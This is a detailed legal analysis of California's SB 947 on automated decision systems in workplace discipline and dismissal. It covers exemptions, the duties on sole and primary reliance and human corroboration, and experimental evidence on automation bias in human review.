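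Section 1522 of the chaptered text still uses the earlier term "worker". It forbids an employer to use an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker" for exercising legal rights. Uber is an employer because it employs office staff, so a driver could argue that "worker" extends this protection to contractors. The argument is not strong, because the act no longer defines "worker", every neighbouring provision refers to employees, and the legislature had just removed contractors from the bill.

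### Discipline and termination only

The duties on reliance, review, notice and data apply only to a "disciplinary or termination decision". These duties do not stop an employer from letting software alone reject applicants, set pay, assign shifts or choose whom to promote. The June drafts defined "employment-related decisions" to include all of these and used that wider term in some provisions, but the definition is not in the signed law. The bans on particular uses in section 1522 are not limited to disciplinary or termination decisions.

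The act does not define discipline or dismissal. A layoff ends the job just as a dismissal for misconduct does, so software that picks whom to lay off is probably covered. Written warnings, unpaid suspensions and punitive demotions are discipline in the ordinary sense. But some ranking tools send managers "coaching prompts" about low scorers, and it is unclear when a coaching session becomes discipline. A sensible test would be whether the employer records the session and counts it towards a later penalty.

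Loss of money is harder to classify. The privacy committee quoted an example from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in which delivery drivers became ineligible for a bonus because their company's AI cameras penalized them when other cars cut them off. The company could call this the result of a pay formula, while the drivers could call it punishment for bad driving they had not done. The same dispute could arise over a scheduling program that gives low scorers fewer shifts. Such a program also gives an employer a way around the law, because an employee whose hours fall far enough may resign without the employer formally deciding to dismiss them.

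### Union contracts and federal work

A union and an employer can agree to opt out of SB 947. Section 1526.5 exempts parties covered by a collective bargaining agreement that "explicitly waives this part in clear and unambiguous terms", sets out pay and working conditions, and "provides protection from algorithmic management". General language about management's right to use technology would not be enough.

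The last condition is weak because the act does not define algorithmic management or set a minimum level of protection, so a contract may give employees less than they give up. A contract that bans automated discipline could arguably qualify, but so could one that only requires the employer to consult the union before installing new software. The legislature seems to have relied on unions to get something worthwhile in return, which is reasonable where the union is strong. A waiver also removes the whole part, including its protection against retaliation, although employees keep their rights under other laws. Because the exemption refers to "parties", an employer might claim that one waiver exempts it from the act for all its staff. The better reading is that staff outside the contract keep their rights, since they have received no substitute protection.

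The federal exemption applies where a federal law or binding federal contract requires an employer to use an ADS or makes its use reasonably necessary. The law or contract must relate to developing aircraft for the national airspace, or products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. A defence contractor that has to monitor staff for leaks of classified information could plausibly qualify. It could not rely on the exemption when scoring its canteen workers, because section 1526.6 limits the exemption to the operations that the federal requirement covers.

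Earlier drafts let employers comply with any regulatory or contractual requirement for supplying the federal government, which could have covered a firm that cleaned federal offices. The privacy committee objected that this reached far beyond national security, and McNerney agreed to the narrower wording. The change may have gone further than intended. The committee gave the operation of aircraft as an example of what McNerney wanted to exempt, but the signed text covers only their development. An airline that uses software to judge whether pilots are fit to fly would struggle to qualify for the exemption, unless the system served a defence contract or federal law overrode the state's rules.

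### The Diallo and Uber Eats cases under the signed text

McNerney cited Ibrahim Diallo's lockout and the Uber Eats courier's suspension to the labour committee as examples of the problem, but the signed law would probably not have covered either case.

Diallo, the developer whose contract lapsed in a computer system, would probably count as an employee. He worked under a manager at the company, and the definition of employer covers a business that takes on staff through a recruiter. The software is less likely to be covered, because it read an expired date and sent out orders without scoring him or recommending anything. The expiry date was a database entry, and access management tools disabled his key card and accounts. The act excludes both databases and access management tools. It is also doubtful that anyone made a termination decision, because the contract ended when nobody renewed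 it. Diallo's best argument would be that the system classified him as dismissed and replaced a manager's judgment. If that succeeded, the employer would have relied solely on an ADS, since the managers did not know why he was locked out.

Pa Edrissa Manjang, the Uber Eats courier, worked in Britain. A courier on the same terms in California would normally be a contractor under Proposition 22, so the Act would not cover him. If he had been an employee there, he would have had a good case. A permanent suspension from the only means of doing the job is a termination, whatever the company calls it. Uber might have claimed that its face check was an access management tool, but by its own account the trigger was a separate flag for suspicious logins, which looks much more like an ADS. Uber would then have had to show either that it did not rely primarily on the flag or that a human had properly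 corroborated it.

### Too broad or too narrow

Business groups objected to the definition of an ADS well before SB 947 existed. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that the definition in SB 7 was broad enough to include "even the simplest software used to manage employee schedules" (CalChamber, 2025). SHRM, a society for human-resources professionals, asked legislators to put "substantially", "materially" or "meaningfully" before "assisting". The law firm Steptoe explained that "assisting" mattered so much because software assists with many decisions but makes few entirely by itself.

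These criticisms applied more strongly to SB 7, which would have required employers to give notice before using a wide range of tools. Under SB 947, a scheduling program can count as an ADS, but using it to schedule shifts creates no duty to review or notify, because scheduling is not discipline. If a manager dismisses someone mainly because that program flagged repeated lateness, the duties apply, and the simplicity of the software seems a poor reason to excuse the employer from checking the flag.

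The objection still has some merit. Once someone shows that an employer used an ADS in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the ADS or that it followed the rules. A wide definition requires more employers to prove this, including some whose decisions the software hardly affected. SHRM later complained of uncertainty and heavy documentation (SHRM talking points on SB 947), and the Business Software Alliance still opposed the bill on 25 August, four days after its last amendment (BSA 2026). Adding "substantially" would have reduced that burden, but it would also have created a second vague threshold alongside "primarily".

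The complaint from the workers' side is that the law omits too many people and decisions. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, welcomed the package of laws Newsom signed but noted that some were narrow and that legislators had scaled others down to get them passed. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that there was "much more to be done". An algorithm that halves someone's shifts or rejects all their job applications can harm them as much as a dismissal, but SB 947 does not require a human to check either decision.

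Supporters of the narrower law can reply that dismissal is among the most serious things an employer does to a worker, and that other rules cover part of what the law leaves out. For example, California's civil rights regulations on automated systems in employment, which took effect in October 2025, already prohibit discrimination in hiring. This reply is fair for applicants rejected because the software is biased, but not for those rejected because it made an ordinary mistake. It is weakest for delivery couriers, whose income software can cut off without a manager's involvement. They have neither SB 947's review nor AB 1340's right to bargain, only whatever appeal their platform provides.

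## Banned uses, sole reliance and the duty to corroborate

Section 1522, which GovBuddy reprints in full, bans employers from using an automated decision system (ADS) in three ways and limits how far they may rely on one to discipline or dismiss workers. Suppose a warehouse packer scans each item before boxing it, and software measures the gaps between scans. One Tuesday, the software records no scans between 10:12 and 10:59. It flags the packer for 47 minutes of idle time and, because this is the packer's third flag in a month, recommends a final warning.

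### Uses that no human check can make lawful

The bans in section 1522(a) have no exception for human review, so an employer that uses software in a forbidden way violates them even if a manager studied the case carefully and made the final decision. A law firm's summary on Mondaq made the same point about a mid-2026 draft, which also banned predicting workers' behaviour and restricted the use of personal data to set pay. The signed law has neither provision.

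The first ban is on using an ADS to "prevent compliance with or violate" any federal, state or local labour, workplace safety, employment or civil rights law. Nearly everything it forbids was already illegal. Suppose the packer missed a quota because they spent part of the 47 minutes on a rest break. Section 2101 of the Labor Code already forbids quotas that leave no time for meal and rest breaks, toilet visits or safety rules, according to a California Legislature analysis of SB 7. An employer may not punish someone for missing a quota that rules out those breaks, or one that it never disclosed. Under such a quota, the warning would be illegal even if a supervisor, rather than an ADS, had timed the packer.

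The ban mostly adds a second way to enforce those laws. An employer that breaches civil rights law through an ADS also breaches SB 947, which has its own $500 penalty. The Labor Commissioner can then act, although the Civil Rights Department normally handles discrimination. The words "prevent compliance" may also cover slightly more than existing law. If the warehouse system has no way to record a rest break, a supervisor who wants to allow breaks can't stop the software from counting them as idle time. The commissioner could arguably object to that design without first working out which packers had lost which breaks.

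The act is less clear about whether the employer must intend the violation. The June draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it, barred an ADS that "results in a violation". The signed text bars using an ADS "to" violate the law. An employer could argue that "to" implies a purpose, so the ban doesn't cover software that accidentally deprives packers of breaks. Workers' lawyers can answer that wage and break laws generally apply regardless of intent, and that an employer who violates them through software has used the software to do so. Either way, the accidental violation would remain illegal under the wage or break law itself.

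An employer also may not use an ADS to infer an employee's protected status under section 12940 of the Government Code, which covers race, religion, disability, medical condition, sex, age, sexual orientation and veteran status, among others. Existing law already forbids employers to discriminate on these grounds, and SB 947 extends the prohibition to inferring the status, even if the employer doesn't treat the employee worse. If the warehouse system infers from the packer's slower pace and longer breaks that the packer is pregnant, the employer violates the ban even if the packer keeps the job and never gets a warning.

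This ban probably doesn't cover software that produces unfair results without inferring anyone's status. For example, a program may mark down people who take frequent short breaks, many of whom have a disability, without estimating who is disabled. Discrimination law may cover such a program.

The ban could also hinder tests for bias. An employer that holds no data on race might estimate it from names and addresses to check whether a ranking tool treats some groups worse. The act has no exception for this. The employer's best defence would be to argue that a program used only for testing does not help anyone make decisions about people, and so is not an ADS. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained more broadly to the privacy committee that the bill would make it harder to develop tools that "can help combat bias in decision making".

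The last ban is on using an ADS to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Tobey and colleagues call this provision unique and broadly worded. The rights include, but are not limited to, those under state and federal employment law. The wording doesn't make clear what is being predicted. The most natural reading is that an employer may not predict that someone will exercise a right, such as joining a union or filing an injury claim, and then punish them for it.

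The word "and" narrows the ban considerably. SB 7 would have made it unlawful to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action", according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, so a prediction alone would have breached it. Under the signed text, the employer apparently has to both make a prediction and take adverse action. The privacy committee quoted the UC Berkeley Labor Center's description of a product with a "Union Vulnerability Index", which flags groups or sites that seem likely to organize. An employer that buys this index and only studies it has probably not breached the ban. If the index marks the packer's shift as high risk and managers discipline the packer to head off a union drive, the employer has breached it.

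Punishing union activity was illegal before SB 947, but laws against retaliation mostly cover what a worker has done. Some also cover what an employer fears a worker may do. The new ban is most useful when software has made a prediction about a worker who has not yet done anything.

### Sole reliance

Section 1522(b)(1) forbids an employer to rely solely on an ADS for a disciplinary or termination decision. If the warehouse system emails the final warning to the packer by itself, the employer has broken this rule, whether or not the packer was idle. If a manager reviews the case the next day and agrees with the warning, the employer is still in violation because it had already made the decision.

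In a 2018 letter about a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore, a lawyer for Amazon described such a system to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes over union rights. Amazon's software tracked each worker's rate and produced warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors", according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog post that takes the quotation from The Verge. An Amazon spokesperson denied that the company dismissed people through an automatic system, and the company said supervisors could override the process. The Baltimore site dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018, out of a full-time staff of about 2,500, but these figures do not measure how many warnings supervisors stopped.

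The power to override the software would not be enough under SB 947. If a warning goes out unless somebody stops it, and nobody reviews it, the employer has relied solely on the software. It is hard to believe that a supervisor who never saw the flag silently agreed with the warning, though an employer might argue this.

Now suppose the system only recommends a final warning for the packer, and the manager clicks "approve" without opening anything else. Section 1522(b)(1) concerns what the employer relied on, and the manager had no information except the recommendation. The employer can still argue that it did not rely solely on the ADS because a person took the last step. Ben Wagner, then at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called this arrangement "quasi-automation" in a 2019 article that SmarterArticles quotes. He warned that rules written for purely automated decisions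 do not apply once people rubber-stamp the result.

California's law is less vulnerable to this problem than a ban on sole reliance alone would be. Even if a court accepted that the click made the decision human, the employer would still have relied primarily on the ADS and so would have needed a human to corroborate the decision, which the manager who clicked did not do. The employer has therefore broken either section 1522(b)(1) or 1522(b)(2), and the packer's case does not depend on which.

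### Corroboration and the scanner log

When an employer relies primarily on ADS output, section 1522(b)(2) requires it to "direct a human to corroborate the decision". The reviewer may use the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". The act gives five examples of the latter:

- supervisors' or managers' evaluations
- personnel files
- employees' work product
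- peer reviews
- witness interviews, which may include relevant online customer reviews

The act doesn't require employers to review these sources. It introduces them as examples with the words "may include, but is not limited to", so an employer can use one of them, something else, or only the system's own data. CDF Labor Law's advice that a manager or personnel officer "will need to review" them is sensible, but it goes further than the act.

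Suppose the manager opens the scanner log before deciding on the packer's warning. It shows no scans under the packer's login from 10:12 to 10:59, as the software reported. The manager confirms the flag and issues the final warning with the required notice. This is lawful on the plain words of the act, because the log is "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output".

The manager's check can catch some of the software's mistakes, such as adding up the gaps wrongly, mixing up two logins or misreading the time. But if the packer spent those 47 minutes mopping up a spill, the manager will repeat the software's mistake because both used the same record.

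Checking the software's output against the data it used is more useful when the software has processed that data heavily, but the act does not make this distinction. An idle-time figure is little more than a subtraction, so someone who rereads the log learns almost nothing new. A chatbot's recommendation to dismiss an employee, based on six months of notes, leaves out nearly everything in them, so a manager who reads the notes could find that the chatbot missed an explanation or confused two employees.

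The act defines "ADS output" to include any data or conclusions that the system generates, so a chart of a packer's idle time is also an output if the software calculated it. A manager who checks only that chart has compared one output with another. The act requires the manager to corroborate the output with the data that went into it or with other relevant information, and the manager would have a weak case that the chart is either.

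Other sources can look independent when they aren't. The packer's personnel file may contain two earlier warnings that came from the same software. A supervisor's evaluation may describe the packer as often idle because the supervisor read that on the dashboard. Similarly, if software scores a hotel receptionist from online customer reviews and recommends dismissal, the person checking the recommendation may corroborate the score with those same reviews.

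After naming the system's own data, the act refers to "other" corroborating or supporting information, which implies that the legislature counted that data as corroborating. A worker's lawyer could object that corroboration ordinarily means support from separate evidence, as when a second witness confirms the first one's story, but that argument is difficult to square with this wording.

The packer has a better argument about what the reviewer must corroborate. Section 1522(b)(2) refers to corroborating "the decision", while section 1522(c) refers to "the ADS output". The scanner log can confirm the 47 minutes without a scan, but not that they deserve a final warning, since that depends on why the packer stopped. If the two phrases mean different things, the reviewer must also consider whether the penalty is appropriate.

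The employer can reply that the software's output included a recommendation to give a final warning, and that its written policy of doing so after three flags supports the penalty. It can also claim that the drafters used the two phrases loosely. The notice provision slightly favours the packer, because the employer must state that a human "reviewed the decision and corroborated the ADS output", which sounds like two tasks. Still, an employer with a clear policy could complete both in a few minutes without learning what happened at the packing station.

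Earlier proposals went further than the signed act. SB 7 would have required the reviewer to consider other relevant information as well as the output, according to Fisher Phillips, and SB 947 called for an independent investigation until late in the legislative process. *McNerney Introduces No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, a February press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, announced a requirement of "independent verification". When the bill passed its final vote, his office described the requirement only as "human oversight and verification". The signed act does not contain the word "independent".

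### The broken scanner

Section 1522(c) bars the employer from using an output that it cannot corroborate, or that the reviewer has judged inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Suppose the warehouse's log also records device faults. The manager sees repeated failed scans starting at 10:12, then normal scans from 10:59 with a different device number. The packer's scanner had broken, and it took 47 minutes to get another. The manager concludes that the flag is inaccurate and drops the warning. The packer receives no notice, because the employer has made no disciplinary decision.

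Checking the system's own data was enough in this case only because the log recorded faults and the manager could read them. If the scanner had failed without sending an error code, the log would have looked the same as if the packer had been idle, though the packer could easily have explained the gap. The act lists witness interviews as one possible source but does not require the reviewer to ask the employee anything before the employer decides.

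The three grounds for rejecting an output cover different kinds of error. An output is inaccurate if the scanner was broken, and incomplete if it leaves out the half-hour the packer spent helping unload a truck. It can also be correct but misleading, for example if it compares a packer of heavy furniture with colleagues who pack phone cases. "Incomplete" could be very broad, because every score leaves something out. An employer would reasonably read it as covering only omissions that could change the decision, but the act does not state that limit.

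Section 1522(c) bars an employer from using output that the reviewer "has concluded" is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. A careless reviewer who sees the fault codes, doesn't understand them and confirms the flag has not reached that conclusion. The packer would have to argue that the employer never really corroborated the output, and the employer would point to the matching times in the log. But once a careful reviewer has rejected the flag, the employer can't safely look for a second reviewer who will approve it, because the first reviewer's conclusion already bars its use.

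A rejected output should not count against the packer later either. The act forbids using it to make "a disciplinary or termination decision", not just the decision under review. But it doesn't require the employer to delete or correct the flag. If Tuesday's flag stays in the system, the software may recommend a final warning two weeks later because it again counts a third flag. Unless the next reviewer knows about the broken scanner, the employer could discipline the packer partly on an output it is barred from using.

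Rejecting the flag does not protect the packer's job. If a supervisor found the packer asleep that afternoon, the employer may issue a warning for that instead. The employer can also still dismiss the packer at will. The packer might well suspect that the rejected flag was the real reason for a dismissal, especially one the next morning. Section 1522(c) would forbid dismissal for that reason, but someone would first have to bring a case.

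### Who the reviewer may be

The act describes the reviewer only as "a human". It does not require the reviewer to have training in the software or in employment law, and it sets no minimum time for the review. It also does not bar reviews by the manager who wants to dismiss the packer or by a clerk the software vendor provides for a fee. A manager who reviews 40 flags in an hour has 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to match two times in a log but not to find out why a scanner recorded nothing.

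The act also does not expressly give the reviewer authority to reverse a decision. Fisher Phillips made the same point about SB 7, which did not require a reviewer to overturn the software's result. SB 947 is stronger here, as the privacy committee noted in comparing the bills, because the employer must drop an output that the reviewer has rejected. A junior clerk's rejection would therefore bind the company. The act protects employees from retaliation for asserting their rights under it or helping to enforce it in any way, but it is uncertain whether that would cover a reviewer whom the company punishes for rejecting too many flags.

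SmarterArticles connects this role with the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who take the blame when a highly automated system fails. The warehouse manager did not choose the idle-time threshold or design the scanner, but the manager's name is on the warning. The comparison is weaker in law, because SB 947 imposes its penalty on the employer, but the manager may still be the easiest person to blame inside the company.

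SB 947 does not require employers to keep a record of the review, and it sets no minimum standard for one, whereas the regulations of California's privacy agency define what counts as human involvement. CDF Labor Law advises employers to use a trained reviewer and document each review. This goes beyond what SB 947 requires, but it would help in a dispute, where an employer may have to prove that it followed the rules. Lawmakers had practical reasons not to prescribe too much, since a café owner who checks one flag a year does not need a certified reviewer or a form. But without a minimum standard, the value of the review depends on people's diligence, and experiments on human review of software give reason to doubt that it is reliable.

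### Sole, primary and lesser reliance

Fisher Phillips found "no clear guidance" in SB 7 on where primary reliance becomes sole reliance, and SB 947 uses the same terms without defining them. This uncertainty has limited practical effect, because an employer that acts on a flag nobody checked breaks the law under either kind of reliance. An employer can usually show that it didn't rely solely on the flag if someone made a real check and it also relied on that person's findings.

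The exception is a decision based only on the flag and the scanner log. A worker's lawyer might call this sole reliance, because all the information came from one system. An employer's lawyer would answer that section 1522(b)(2) expressly allows a reviewer to use the system's data, and that this permission would mean little if using the data still violated section 1522(b)(1). The employer's reading is stronger, at least where the reviewer had a real chance to reject the flag.

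Much more depends on the boundary between primary and lesser reliance, since the duties of review, notice and description apply only above it. Courts could draw the line in several ways. Suppose the manager could put numbers on the reasons for the packer's warning, with the idle-time flag counting for 40%, a colleague's complaint for 35% and lateness for 25%:

- **Largest factor:** The employer relied primarily on the ADS, since the flag counted for more than anything else. New York City's hiring rules include a similar test.
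- **More than half:** The employer did not, because the other reasons together counted for 60%.
- **Deciding factor:** The answer depends on whether the manager would have issued the warning without the flag.

In ordinary English, "primarily" means "mainly" or "chiefly", which fits either of the first two tests. Few managers could give honest percentages in any case, because they would be describing their reasons afterwards, when they already know which answer lets them avoid the paperwork.

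None of these tests is easy to apply to software that selects whom to investigate. Suppose the warehouse has 200 packers, the system flags five, and a manager spends a day examining each one. The manager finds that one has been taking long lunches and dismisses that person based on gate records and witnesses. The flag had little weight in the final decision, so the employer can say that it did not rely primarily on the ADS. Yet some of the other 195 packers, whom nobody investigated, may have taken equally long lunches. A court that applied the deciding-factor test could find primary reliance here, but the phrase "to make a disciplinary or termination decision" suggests that reliance should be judged by the reasons for the decision itself, which favours the employer.

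A more thorough review may also release the employer from its duty to give notice. A manager who only compares the flag with the log is still relying primarily on the ADS and must send the packer a notice. But if the manager interviews three colleagues and watches the camera footage, the decision may rest mainly on that evidence, and the employer can argue that it owes no notice. This makes some sense, because the software had less influence on the decision, but the packer may never learn that software started the investigation.

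Employers therefore have a reason to describe a system as one factor among several. A company can write this into its personnel policy, and managers can add a line about attitude or teamwork to each warning. The description is not conclusive, because in a case under section 1522(b) or (c) the employer may have to prove how much it relied on the software. But an employee who gets no notice may not know that software was involved, and so may not bring a case.

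This incentive is weaker if a quick look at the log and a standard notice are enough to comply. An employer would then save little by skipping them, and would take a risk if a court later found that its reliance was primary. CDF Labor Law recommends human review of "any ADS or AI-assisted recommendation" before discipline or termination, with no exception for minor factors. An employer that followed this advice would not have to decide before each review whether its reliance was primary, but would still have to decide when to send the notice.

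### How lawyers and advocates read the duties

Lawyers who advise employers tend to see the vague terms as a reason for caution. Danielle Ochs of Ogletree Deakins told the Guardian that California's new workplace AI laws "have teeth", but objected that "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" did not reflect reality, according to SmarterArticles. That number is exaggerated for SB 947, and most of its duties apply to decisions rather than tools.

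The business groups that opposed the bill in June told the privacy committee they understood the concern about people disciplined or dismissed "solely based on automated tools", but complained that the bill was not tailored to those cases. Banning only sole reliance would have met that complaint. However, employers could then have avoided the law with a single click, as in the packer's case. The ban therefore needed some rule about primary reliance to have much effect.

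On the workers' side, a coalition that included the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the same committee that SB 947 required "independent corroboration". That fairly described the June draft, but a lawyer for the packer would now have to argue for a similar requirement from the verb "corroborate" and its object, "the decision". The argument has some force where the log plainly doesn't show what matters, such as why the scanner recorded nothing, but less where the data is detailed enough to explain what happened.

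Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told Merchant that the new laws were a "breakthrough moment", since employers had until then used monitoring and algorithmic management with "literally no rules of the road". She could be right even if section 1522 is read narrowly, because the weakest lawful check still requires somebody to open the packer's log before the warning goes out. SB 947 does not direct any agency to define "solely", "primarily" or "corroborate", so unless the Labor Commissioner publishes guidance, employers will probably learn what those words mean from the first citations and lawsuits after July 2027.

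## Whether human reviewers catch a system's errors

When an employer disciplines a worker mainly because of a software flag, the protection SB 947 gives depends on how well the human reviewer can spot a wrong flag.

Suppose software screens 10,000 workers, of whom 100 have committed misconduct. It correctly flags 90 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900, or 198 people. The software is right about nearly 98% of the workforce, but 69% of the 288 people it flags have done nothing wrong, because innocent workers far outnumber guilty ones. A manager who knows only that the system is "98% accurate" will expect nearly every flag to be correct.

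An employer that acts on every flag disciplines all 198 innocent workers. A reviewer who rejects 80% of the false flags reduces the number to about 40, while one who rejects only 10% reduces it to about 178.

The number of flags a reviewer rejects is a poor measure of the review, though. Someone who rejected 80% of flags at random would also leave about 40 innocent people facing discipline, but would let off 72 of the 90 offenders. To do better than chance, the reviewer needs information that distinguishes the offenders from the innocent.

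### Why rereading the same data catches few errors

The system's own data, which the act allows a reviewer to rely on alone, often lacks that information. Suppose all 198 false flags came from warehouse software that flags packers for gaps between scans. In 20 cases, the software mixed up two logins or added up the gaps wrongly. In the other 178, the packer was doing work the scanner could not record, such as mopping up a spill. A careful, unbiased reviewer who reads only the scanner log can reject the first 20 flags, but the other 178 will look correct, so the reviewer catches only about 10% of the false flags.

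These proportions are invented, and a more detailed log would improve them. If the log had enough information for reviewers to explain 60% of the false flags, and they read it the same way, 79 people would be wrongly disciplined. Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all see the same poor data, such as the Uber Eats courier's dark selfie.

The reviewer could resolve many of the 178 remaining cases by asking the packers what happened. But some guilty workers will say they were mopping, so the reviewer may also need a colleague's account or camera footage.

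### Experiments on automation bias

Reviewers also miss errors that they have the information to detect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to software. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen software make a mistake discount its advice, even if it is still more accurate than human judgment.

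In 1999 Skitka and colleagues showed that people in flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In 2019 Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with and without a risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions. Green later argued that people mostly cannot do the checking that human oversight laws assign to them, and that requiring it can make faulty software look acceptable.

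Researchers have since run larger experiments on personnel decisions, though mostly on hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 528 US adults from an online panel. For each of four vacancies, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with equally good work histories, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had no advice for the first vacancy. For the other three, they saw recommendations labelled as coming from AI, which the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

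Without AI advice, participants chose a mostly white group for well-paid jobs 49% of the time. That rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white ones. When the AI's bias was moderate, participants' choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 45% less likely to choose a mostly white group for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates.

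These effects are very large, but the study's design made the AI's advice easy to follow. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by agreeing with the AI, and having to choose three candidates forced an uneven split. Most participants had little or no hiring experience. A manager with evidence that a flag is wrong has a better reason to resist it. The result applies best to a reviewer whose evidence doesn't show whether the flag is right, such as someone with only a scanner log.

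Professionals in a European experiment were far less likely to follow a system's advice, but a biased system still changed the outcome. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the 2023 experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. About a third worked alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

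The professionals followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often, but not very often. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Those working without an AI slightly favoured women. With the generic AI, the group as a whole discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the nationality gap.

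Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, since participants overrode the advice so freely. But they didn't override it in the right cases. This suggests to employers that frequent overrides do not prove that the review works, and that warning reviewers about a system's bias may not be enough. The participants saw only six facts about each applicant and could not look for more, so the experiment does not test a reviewer who investigates.

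Hiring experiments can't easily measure how many errors people catch, because there is rarely one right candidate. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task with right answers, though not a personnel task. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Each participant checked ten figures against the original tables. The results cover the last seven, including four in which the researchers had planted errors.

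Participants caught 82% of misspelt or made-up numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules on what to count, they caught only 31%, though those rules were on the same screen. If managers rejected 82% of false flags, about 36 of the 198 innocent workers would still face discipline; if they rejected 31%, about 137 would. A manager can see that two logins don't match, but deciding whether unloading a truck counts as idle time requires understanding the company's rules.

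Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they missed fewer errors. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small, or that people may already have been doing their best. A manager may try harder when someone's job is at stake, but effort will not help much if the manager misunderstands the rule.

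### Managers who reject bad ratings

Managers judging their own staff can be too reluctant to accept an algorithm's negative results. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment by Lin, Cheng and Humphreys in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's customer relationship score. About 60% used the score when it was high, compared with 42% when it was low. Reluctance to use low scores was associated with worry about the relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was flawed.

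A manager who rejects a system's flags to keep the peace is an unreliable safeguard for workers, because that manager will reject correct flags too, much as a reviewer who rejects them at random does. This leniency benefits employees whose managers value the relationship. It is less likely to help employees reviewed by a distant office, where the reviewer has no relationship to protect.

Managers were no more willing to use low ratings when they could change the final score. Letting them change how much each part of the customer feedback counted raised use of low ratings to 63%, apparently because they felt they understood the calculation. The researchers see this as a remedy for leniency. But they measured whether managers used the score, not whether it was right, and a manager who is comfortable with a calculation could also accept a wrong result more readily.

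There is much less evidence on dismissals. *Blame the Machine?* (2022) describes an online experiment with 288 people on promoting and dismissing staff, but it measured how likely they were to delegate the decision to an algorithm, not whether they would catch its mistakes. The percentages from hiring or data-checking experiments are therefore not reliable estimates of error rates for reviews under SB 947, but they do give reason to expect that a quick review will miss many errors.

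### Pooled results on people working with AI

A review could also make decisions worse if the software is more accurate than the reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that compared people working with AI against either one working alone. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g). They did better than people alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

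Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 420 papers, they found that people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70% of people without it. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

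Results varied widely between experiments, and the performance measures included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI alone. That analysis also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based tools, so it applies better to a manager who consults a chatbot than to a warehouse system that counts idle minutes. The 2024 analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, is more relevant to the warehouse system.

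The most useful finding for SB 947 is that, in the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and software did better when each handled a different part of the task. For example, the software could find long gaps between scans, and the manager could find out why they happened. A manager who counts the gaps again is repeating work that software does well. The finding is exploratory, because experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

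### What improves review, and what the act requires

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out three broad needs: reviewers must understand the system, be able to change the outcome, and be willing to do the job attentively. SB 947 deals mainly with the ability to change the outcome.

Independent evidence is probably the most valuable condition, because it lets a reviewer find errors that cannot be found in the system's data alone. The act permits a reviewer to use such evidence but does not require it.

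**Judging before seeing the score** might also help reviewers catch errors. In the University of Washington experiment, people chose evenly between racial groups when they had no AI advice. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people who first wrote down their own choice would then resist the AI's advice. This would be hard to arrange for misconduct flags, since a manager who receives a file can guess why it arrived. An employer could mix in the records of unflagged workers without saying which were flagged, which would also show how often reviewers find misconduct in records the software had not flagged. The act does not require this. It directs a person to corroborate a decision, so the reviewer starts from the software's conclusion.

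The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is unclear. In the emissions experiment, the time people spent was barely correlated with their accuracy. Once Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also raised more false alarms. They also cite earlier research in which time pressure made people stick more closely to an AI's suggestion. More time should help most when the reviewer has other information to check, but SB 947 sets no minimum review time.

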